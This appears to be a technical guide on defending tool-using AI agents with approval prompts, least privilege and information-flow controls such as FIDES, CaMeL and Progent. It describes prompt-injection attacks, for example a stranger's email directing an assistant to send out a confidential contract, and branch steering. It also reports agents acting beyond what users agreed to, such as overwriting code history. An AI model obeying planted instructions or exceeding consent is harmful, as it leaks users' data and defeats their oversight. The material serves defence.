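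The user's answer doesn't carry over when an agent delegates a sub-task. A user may be happy to let the main agent send emails, but not a delegated agent that has just read a stranger's web page. An "always" given during the sub-task doesn't pass back to its parent either, so approval for one narrow job can't apply to the rest of the conversation. Agent Framework made a similar fix in Python version 1.26.0, which keeps approvals separate when one agent serves as another's tool.

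Remote systems can't supply the answer either. AG2 stores "always" answers among an agent's conversation variables, which some protocols let the agent share with other systems. AG2 removes these answers from everything it sends or receives over such a protocol. Otherwise, a remote caller could send an "always" for `delete_account` with its first message, and the agent's owner would never see a prompt.

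If the developer hasn't provided a way to ask a person, AG2 raises an error and ends the turn without running the tool. An agent served over AG-UI sends the question to the connected client instead. Ending the turn is a good choice because a model that received an ordinary tool failure might look for another way to do the same thing.

A model has more freedom after a person explicitly refuses a call than when there is nobody to ask. AG2 returns the refusal to the model as a message, and the agent can then try something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises the same problem. Someone who stops an agent from reading a password file may object only to reading that file, or may not want the agent to do anything that requires the password. Microsoft's samples now include an instruction not to retry a call the user has rejected,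 but the model could still try a different call with the same effect. A developer could offer two buttons, one that refuses the call and one that ends the task.

AG2's time limit on approval prompts used to have no effect. The default was 30 seconds, but the clock started only after the person had answered, so a prompt could wait forever. AG2 has fixed this and changed the default to no limit, so that existing programs don't start failing when someone takes a minute to read. If a developer sets a limit and it expires, the turn ends, and a late "yes" doesn't run the call. This can stop someone from approving a refund request left on the screen since yesterday, when a colleague may already have paid the customer another way.

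A program can also ask again before refusing a call. The sample code in *what happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026) repeats the question after silence or an unrecognisable reply, stops at once if the user answers no, and refuses the call after a fixed number of attempts. This handles typing mistakes more leniently than AG2 does, and it is equally safe because the code never treats silence as approval.

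AG2's weakest choice is to offer "always" by default, even for dangerous tools. The example in its documentation is a tool that permanently deletes an account. A user who typed `always` when asked about account `abc-123` would also approve deleting every other account the agent chose in that conversation. Developers should set `allow_always=False` for tools like this.

### When an approved call runs twice

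*Human-in-the-loop approvals* (2026), a developer guide to Agent Framework, reports a serious fault in agents that run on Microsoft's Foundry service:

1. A user approves a call, and the tool runs once, as it should.
2. The application continues the conversation by sending the ID of the last response, so that the service can find the earlier messages.
3. On this next turn, the service runs the approved tool again without asking, whatever the user's new message says.

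The guide's example tool is `transfer_money`. A user who approved a transfer and then asked an unrelated question could send the money twice, with no sign of the second transfer on the screen. The fault also appeared when the investigator called the hosted service directly, which rules out the user interface as the cause.

The guide links the fault to issue 6851 in Agent Framework's public tracker and a related problem to issue 6828, and lists both as open in July 2026. It isn't clear whether Microsoft has fixed them since. The release notes from 1 October to 13 November list many approval fixes but neither issue number. Microsoft's hosting package of 12 November, which is still a beta, rejects replayed and duplicate approvals before running anything, but Microsoft promises this only for workflows hosted through a newer interface. Microsoft also says the package doesn't guarantee that a tool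 with outside effects will run exactly once.

Teams that use hosted agents should therefore test for the fault. The guide recommends approving a call, sending several unrelated messages and checking that the action happened only once. As a workaround, the application can omit the previous response's ID when it starts the turn after an approval, but the agent then loses some of its memory of the conversation.

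The test should check the affected account, not the chat, because a tool can also fail to run after the user approves it. According to the guide, one of Agent Framework's adapters handled approvals locally and never forwarded them to the hosted agent, so the tool never ran even though the user clicked "approve" and received a normal reply.

#### Using each approval once

An approval that remains valid after the call has run is a standing permission that nobody meant to give. An application can avoid this by storing each approved call and deleting it at the moment of use:

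```python
def run_approved(approval_id, user):
    # Find this user's approval and delete it in one step.
    approval = approvals.take(approval_id, user.id)
    if approval is None:
        raise Refused("no unused approval")
    if approval.expires_at < now():
        raise Refused("approval expired")
    return run_call(approval.call, approval.request)
```

A second attempt fails because no approval remains. The arguments come from the server's record, so the client can't change them. The executor, `run_call`, makes the four checks described earlier. It has to repeat them after the approval because the order may have changed while the request was waiting.

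This code doesn't handle a crash just after the program contacts the payment service, when the application may have no record of whether the customer received the money. Retrying could refund the customer twice, but giving up could leave them without a refund. Microsoft advises developers to make such operations idempotent, so that repeating one has no further effect. For a refund, the application could send the approval ID to the payment service as a unique reference. The application can then safely repeat the request if the service detects references it has already used.

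### Do people notice dangerous calls?

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of calls if 97% of them were safe and wanted.

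The August article reports a much more informative experiment. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of those who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 prompts.

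The testers worked in a special environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The decline over a session might also be partly due to who was left, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to show that its automatic alternative was better. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful than these testers for their approval to count as strong protection.

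People also turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Many users had written rules that always allowed `python` or `node`, which can run almost anything.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt hadn't given enough information. The command `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but its effect depends on what the script contains. People file reports when something goes wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often approval fails, but they suggest that boredom and unhelpful prompts are both common causes.

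A long record of approvals is poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. An application that used past decisions to learn which calls to approve automatically could end up approving the kinds of calls that the user had accepted only because they were tired.

### Asking less often

The usual reply to these findings is that people should see fewer prompts, and only for calls that matter. A sandbox can make many prompts unnecessary. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use of Claude Code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic has since argued for fixed limits on files, networks and execution instead of relying on prompts or the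 model's caution alone. But a sandbox can't make a refund or an email safe, because those calls are meant to affect something outside it.

An automatic classifier can review calls that a sandbox can't contain. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in March that sends riskier calls to a model, which decides whether to allow them. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so an attacker can't persuade it through a web page and the agent can't persuade it by justifying a call. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

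In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. This difference is large, even allowing for the artificial setting.

The classifier does worse when the danger is less obvious. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised that the action was risky but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a set of code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of important infrastructure. That is good advice, but the experiment suggests that careful review is rarer than most teams think.

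A task that one agent delegates to another can also mislead the classifier, because it looks like a request from the user. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the user's real request is still available for comparison. It also checks the second agent's actions before that agent returns its results, in case hostile text took control of it during the task.

Developers can also write simple rules that approve some calls without a prompt. An example in Microsoft's *Agent Harness* automatically approves share trades when the price times the quantity is less than $1,000. As written, the rule would approve a hundred trades of $999 each. It would also approve a quantity of minus 500, because the total would be negative. A rule that skips a prompt needs as much care as any other security check, and this one should at least require a positive quantity and limit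 the day's total.

Showing fewer prompts may not be enough to make people pay attention. About 83% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. A prompt's content probably matters as much as how often prompts appear. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users must reject plans just because they want a different approach, but the rejections still show that people read plans and form opinions about them.

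*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested an approval prompt that restates the user's request and shows the combined consequences of the agent's actions. The prompt led to better understanding, faster decisions and fewer unsafe approvals than a log containing the same evidence, although the study was too small to be sure about the approval rates. The idea is promising because a call can look harmless until someone connects it with the calls before it.

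For a refund, most of the useful information is already in the application's records. The approval prompt could show that the customer paid £50, has already received £50 back, and would now receive another £50, instead of showing `issue_refund` and an order number. The application should write this text itself, because an attacker who can influence the agent's calls can also influence how the agent explains them.

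## Limiting what each agent may do and which data may flow

Approval prompts only work if a person notices the bad call. A developer can also make the program block certain calls regardless of what the model writes. One way is least privilege, which gives each component only the authority its task requires. Another is information-flow tracking, which records where data came from and who may read it, and checks those records before each call.

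Suppose Dana negotiates supplier contracts for a company and has an assistant with three tools: `read_mail`, `open_contract` and `send_mail`. Dana asks it to go through the day's mail and send a colleague, Lee, a summary of anything about the Harlow contract. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to email the full contract to an outside address.

### Who can propose a call, who can run it, and with which keys

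In AutoGen 0.2 and AG2 Classic, a developer applies least privilege by limiting both of a tool's registrations to the agents that need them. If a mail agent and a contracts agent shared an executor, it would run `open_contract` for either of them, so each agent needs its own executor. In AutoGen 0.4 and Agent Framework, a single list of tools determines both what an agent's model can propose and what the agent can run.

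Neither registration affects a function's credentials. `open_contract` uses whatever key the developer gives it. A key to the whole archive would let a misled agent open every contract the company has, while a key that covers only Dana's current negotiations would limit the loss even if every other control failed. `read_mail` likewise needs a token that can read mail but not send or delete it.

### Values the model never supplies

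The application can keep some values away from the model by injecting them when the tool runs. In this sketch, the application creates the tool after Dana has signed in:

```python
def make_send_tool(user, token):
    def send_to_colleague(name: str, body: str) -> str:
        """Send mail to one of the user's colleagues."""
        address = directory.lookup(name, company=user.company)
        return mail.send(address, body, token=token)
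    return send_to_colleague
```

A schema built from this function's signature contains only `name` and `body`. The model never receives the token, so a hostile message cannot make the model reveal it. A message also cannot change the company, because that value comes from Dana's login.

Frameworks have their own features for this, such as AG2's `Depends`, which calculates values and passes them to a tool at execution time. Whichever feature developers use, they should print the schema that the model receives and confirm that the injected parameters aren't in it, because the model can fill in any parameter in the schema.

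An injected value is only as trustworthy as its source. If a `reply` tool takes the address from the original message and a stranger sent that message, the reply goes to the stranger, even though the model can't choose the address.

### One agent, three agents, or a rule about contracts

If one agent has all three tools, the stranger's message enters the same context as Dana's request. If the model follows the message, it opens the contract and emails it, and both calls pass the four dispatch checks. A sandbox that permits outgoing mail doesn't prevent this either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an attacker can send sensitive data out in a plausible email.

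The developer could instead give each tool to a different agent and have a coordinator pass messages between them. The mail agent then can't open a contract or send anything. However, it reports what the mail says, and its report may include the stranger's request. If the coordinator treats that request as the next task, the contracts agent and the sending agent will carry it out.

Dividing the tools among agents may help a little. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Progent* that attacks succeeded slightly less often against an AutoGen team than against single agents, although the team also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

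Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that dividing the tools can't guarantee safety while agents pass free text. Their standard is control-flow integrity, which means that an agent's calls stay within a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. They consider a hierarchy of two or more agents, in which at least one tool returns untrusted text. The agent with that tool must have another agent either below it or above it:

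- If there is an agent below, some user request will make the first agent read the text and then write the second agent's instructions from it.
- If there is an agent above, some request will make that agent call the first one, read its answer, and call it again with instructions based on the answer.

In both cases, untrusted text ends up in an agent's instructions, even if each agent would be secure alone. The proof assumes that users can make any request that chains two tools. A product that accepts only a few fixed requests might therefore avoid the problem.

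A third option is to have code outside the models enforce a rule that text derived from a contract may go only to people allowed to read that contract.

| Arrangement | What the stranger's message can achieve | What keeps the contract inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all three tools | The assistant emails the contract to the stranger | The model's resistance |
| Three agents that pass free text | The same, if the request survives each relay | The resistance of several models |
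| Either design, with the rule | A misleading summary, or an unwanted email without contract text | Code that checks each outgoing email |

### How labels follow the data

To enforce the rule, the program has to know that a summary came from a contract. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the data. If the agent produces something from *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both sources are, and

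readers(result) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

Dana and Lee may read the Harlow contract, and Dana and the stranger may read the stranger's message. Only Dana may read anything the model writes after reading both, because its permitted readers are {Dana, Lee} ∩ {Dana, stranger} = {Dana}.

Before each call, FIDES can apply two policies:

1. A call with consequences may run only if no untrusted data influenced it.
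2. A call that sends data to a set of recipients *R* may run only if *R* ⊆ readers(data).

The second policy stops the contract from reaching the stranger, but it would still let the stranger's message trigger an email without confidential content. The first policy prevents untrusted text from triggering any email. Used alone, it would let Dana send a contract to an outside lawyer, because that instruction comes from a trusted source.

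#### When labels restrict too much

Labels tend to spread until the agent can do very little. In the example, once the model has read the stranger's message and the contract, the second policy blocks it from sending Lee the summary, which is what Dana asked for. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. An ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the benchmark's four groups. Adding only labels and policies reduced this to 42%.

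FIDES reduces the spread by hiding untrusted data from the model that plans the work:

1. `read_mail` returns the stranger's message with an untrusted label.
2. FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in another variable.
4. The planning model calls `send_mail` with Lee as the recipient and the second variable as the body.
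5. FIDES checks the labels, fills in the text and sends the email.

The planning model chooses the tool and the recipient without reading the hostile text, so the developer can require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted body. Whoever wrote that text may still influence the summary, for example by causing the second model to leave something out.

#### When untrusted text has to choose the next action

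Dana might ask the assistant to create a calendar event if anyone has requested a meeting. The planning model can't decide without learning something about the mail. FIDES limits what it learns by having the second model answer only yes or no, which gives the attacker at most one bit of influence over the planning model. A choice from a short list of actions works in the same way.

This doesn't work for a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the plan has to come from the email. Several AgentDojo tasks are like this, such as reading a file and following its payment instructions. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo tasks as ones where the next step depends on tool results, but the share is more than 40% among tasks that involve banking or Slack. FIDES is therefore likely to block much of an invoice-paying agent's work or send it to a person.

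#### What FIDES achieved

Without any defence, 152 attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, and none succeeded with FIDES and its policies. When nobody was attacking, FIDES completed an average of 50% of the tasks. Costa and colleagues stress that this was eight points better than the ordinary agent under the same policies. But the ordinary agent completed 84% without policies, which also matters to a developer deciding whether to adopt FIDES. That is a large drop, although a better model reduces it. With OpenAI's o1, completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

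Costa and colleagues reported zero successful attacks against FIDES only after reading the records and reclassifying three that AgentDojo's own scoring had counted as successes. In some of the cases they reclassified across the study, the policy allowed the action the attacker wanted. They also marked a field as untrusted if the benchmark planted an attack in that type of field. Developers of a real mail assistant have no list of the fields attackers will use and might trust one that an attacker can write to.

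FIDES tracks the data in each call, but not what an outsider can infer from the fact that the call was made. If Dana asks the assistant to email Harlow only when the contract contains a penalty clause, the email's arrival reveals that the clause exists. To prevent this, FIDES would have to block almost all outside messages after the agent had read anything confidential.

### FIDES in Microsoft Agent Framework

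Microsoft added FIDES to the Python version of Agent Framework as an experimental feature, which Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May. It requires version 1.3.0 or later. Developers label the tools that supply data and set limits on the tools that send it:

```python
@tool(additional_properties={"source_integrity": "untrusted"})
async def read_mail(count: int) -> dict: ...

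@tool    # its code labels each result "private"
async def open_contract(reference: str) -> list[Content]: ...

@tool(additional_properties={"max_allowed_confidentiality": "private"})
async def send_to_colleague(name: str, body: str) -> dict: ...

@tool(additional_properties={"max_allowed_confidentiality": "public"})
async def send_outside(address: str, body: str) -> dict: ...
```

The example needs two sending tools because this version has three levels of confidentiality (`public`, `private` and `user_identity`) instead of lists of readers. A single `send_mail` tool would have the same limit for every recipient, so it would either block contract summaries to Lee or let them go to the stranger. `send_to_colleague` must itself check that the recipient works for the company.

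The limit applies to everything the planning model has read during the run, so once the assistant has opened a contract, it can't use `send_outside` even to write "Thank you, we received your message." The developer could handle outside replies in a separate run that never opens a contract.

The default for unlabelled tools is dangerous in this application. Agent Framework treats their output as public as well as untrusted, although Microsoft's documentation says that an unlabelled tool "fails closed" because its output is untrusted. If the developer forgot to label `open_contract`, the confidentiality limit on `send_outside` wouldn't stop a contract from leaving. Setting `default_confidentiality` to `private` would be much safer, although developers would then have to label the public sources.

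Developers can first run FIDES with enforcement off to see which legitimate calls it would block. They can also have it ask a person about each violation instead of refusing the call.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a more precise version for MCP servers that does use lists of readers. Before sending a message to a Teams channel, it looks up the channel's members. If the conversation includes untrusted data and some members aren't allowed to read the message, it asks the user and lists those members. Servers can supply labels with their results, but an application should accept labels only from servers it trusts, because a hostile server could label its own output as trusted.

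### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the mail

FIDES lets a model choose one action at a time. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, has a model write the whole plan first. It builds on Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern from 2023, which separates a privileged model that can plan actions from a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For Dana's request, it might write:

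```python
message = read_mail(latest=True)
ref = ask_quarantined("Which contract is this about?", message)
contract = open_contract(ref)
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise the main terms.", contract)
send_mail(to="lee@ourfirm.example", body=summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program and never shows the results to the privileged model. The stranger's message therefore can't add a second email, but it can change `ref` so that Lee receives a summary of the wrong contract. It could do more harm if Dana had asked the assistant to send the summary to an address given in the message, because the stranger would then choose the recipient.

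For such cases, the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each call, it runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the arguments and their records and allows or denies the call. A policy for `send_mail` could deny the call if any recipient isn't allowed to read the body.

#### Keeping instructions and data apart between agents

To prevent boundary laundering, in which one CaMeL agent's data becomes the next agent's instructions, Peters-Gill and colleagues designed multi-CaMeL. It gives each message between agents two parts:

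```python
sending_agent(
    message="Send the content to the recipient.",
    variables={"recipient": "Lee", "content": summary},
)
```

The second agent's planning model reads only `message`. The interpreter rejects the call if any part of `message` depends on a tool's output. It also keeps the labels on everything in `variables`. With this change, the mail agent can pass on the stranger's text without turning it into a task.

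They tested both versions on their multi-agent form of AgentDojo with five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that still worked against the separate CaMeL agents had crossed from one agent to another as free text. These tests used no policies on data, so they measure only how well CaMeL protects the plan.

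Task completion fell most clearly on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. Using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drops were 13.4 points and another 0.85. Most of the failures occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. For example, if the Harlow contract turned out to depend on a separate amendment, the program couldn't open the amendment unless the plan already allowed for it.

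Planning ahead is even harder for agents that control a computer by clicking on the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had a model write plans with branches for whatever might appear next. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo, and about half of their steps were alternatives that never ran. The system retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

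An attacker can also influence which branch of an agent's plan runs without changing the plan itself. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement leads the agent to follow its plan for dismissing cookie notices, and the click opens the attacker's site.

### Progent: rules on tools and their arguments

Shi and colleagues' Progent requires much less change to an agent. It checks every call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. For Dana's request, the rules might be:

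```text
allow read_mail
allow open_contract  when reference == "Harlow"
allow send_mail      when to == "lee@ourfirm.example"
```

Writing rules like these by hand for every request would be impractical, so Progent has a language model write them. The model produces the first set from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything hostile. It can propose changes as the agent gets more information, so the stranger's message might cause the model to add the outside address.

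Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check each proposed change. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and *A*(*P*′) the set under the proposed rules, Progent applies the change automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any change that would allow a new call needs a person's approval. Only 6% of changes in the AgentDojo tests needed it, so the person would see few prompts.

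With GPT-4o and no defence, 39.9% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded, and Progent cut that to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed about the same on both. In these tests, every expansion was approved automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver could not stop any of them, so the low attack rates must come mostly from the rules that the model wrote. The first set of rules alone cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, and the rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules.

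Progent was also tested on an AutoGen team of one coordinator and six specialists. A single set of rules covered the whole team, which suits agents that all work for the same user. The rules stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Progent preserves more of an agent's usefulness than FIDES partly because it provides weaker security guarantees. Its rules check a call's arguments but not where the data came from. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to compare two suppliers' contracts and then answer a question from Harlow, one of the suppliers. The rules would have to allow the assistant to open both contracts and email Harlow. A hostile message could then cause it to send Harlow the other supplier's prices without breaking any rule. A label on the other supplier's contract would prevent this.

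### Permitted sequences of calls

A developer can also restrict which agent may call which. Jha and colleagues proposed ControlValve in 2025 to do this and so prevent control-flow hijacking. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes its two stages. Before the agents read any untrusted text, a model generates a graph of permitted calls and a plain-language rule for each one. While the agents work, code checks each call against the graph, and a second model checks whether the call follows its rule.

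If Dana had asked only for a summary of the day's mail, the graph would include the mail agent and the sending agent but no path to the contracts agent, and the stranger's message couldn't create one. But Dana's actual request mentions a contract, so the path has to exist. The defence then depends on the rule and on the model that judges it. A rule as loose as "open contracts when relevant" would leave a gap for the whole task.

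The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that the graph needs a controlled way to change when developers add agents or the agents have good reason to revise their plan. It also describes attacks that involve no call between agents. A hostile message that one agent saves in shared memory can influence another agent later, so a defence has to check the memory too.

*SafeFlow* (2026) combines sequences with labels. It builds a graph from the agents' plans, messages and tool calls, and searches it for paths from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. Fixed rules make the final decision, but a model helps to build the graph, so a hostile message might still make the model miss a connection.

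CaMeLoT checks the order of calls before any of them run. It turns a CaMeL plan into a diagram of every route the program could take and tests each route against rules such as

AG(send_mail → recipient_trusted),

where AG means "at every point on every route". Rules can also require something to happen eventually, such as closing a support ticket before the task ends. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the route that breaks it and the model tries to repair the plan. This avoids starting a long task that CaMeL would have to stop at the last step. The drawback is that CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it will sometimes reject a safe plan.

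### What the protection costs

| Defence | Attack test | Successful attacks, before and after | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| CaMeL in each agent | Multi-agent AgentDojo, five models | 12.9% → 0.2% | Down 21.6 points on AssetOpsBench |
| Multi-CaMeL | Multi-agent AgentDojo, five models | 12.9% → 0.0% | Down 24.8 points on AssetOpsBench |
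| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | Little change |

The differences in the last column mostly reflect how much each defence restricts what untrusted text can do. Progent is the easiest to add to an existing agent. For an assistant that handles confidential contracts, the labels in FIDES or CaMeL are worth a substantial loss of convenience, because only they distinguish a harmless email to Harlow from one that contains another supplier's prices.

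### Filters and trained resistance

Many developers rely on defences that are easier to add because they don't change the agent's design. A filter scans tool results for planted instructions. Other methods mark untrusted text with special delimiters or repeat the user's request after each result. Model companies also train models to give instructions in tool results less weight than those from users.

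Shi and colleagues tested three detectors on AgentDojo, and all three missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. Trained models did much better. With no other defence, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist planted instructions.

Those were fixed attacks, though. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) trained an attacking model by trial and error against defences of this kind. The attacker usually succeeded by imitating a system-level prompt, and Meta SecAlign offered "essentially no protection". A success rate of 4.8% on a standard benchmark is therefore very weak evidence of how a defence would perform against a determined attacker. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers who adapted to their targets got past 12 defences in one earlier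 study and all eight in another.

Human attackers have had less success against individual models, but they have had some against every model tested. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% is too high for a mail assistant, because a stranger can send hundreds of messages at almost no cost.

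The main advantage of FIDES and CaMeL over filters and training is that rewording a message doesn't change its label. That's a better reason to trust them than their scores on AgentDojo, where the attacks were fixed in advance too. But it only helps if the labels and the code are correct. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes leaves a value marked as trusted when untrusted data determined which branch of the program set it. An adaptive attacker would look for gaps like this, for a tool with a missing label, or for a user who approves too readily. Shi and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that exploits careless users and report that Progent still blocked much of it.

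Developers can combine the two approaches. Adding Progent to Claude Sonnet 4 reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. Trained resistance also matters for harm that no rule about tools or recipients can prevent. For example, the stranger's message could persuade the quarantined model to report that Harlow has agreed to a lower price. The summary could then reach Lee through a permitted call, without any confidential data leaving the company.
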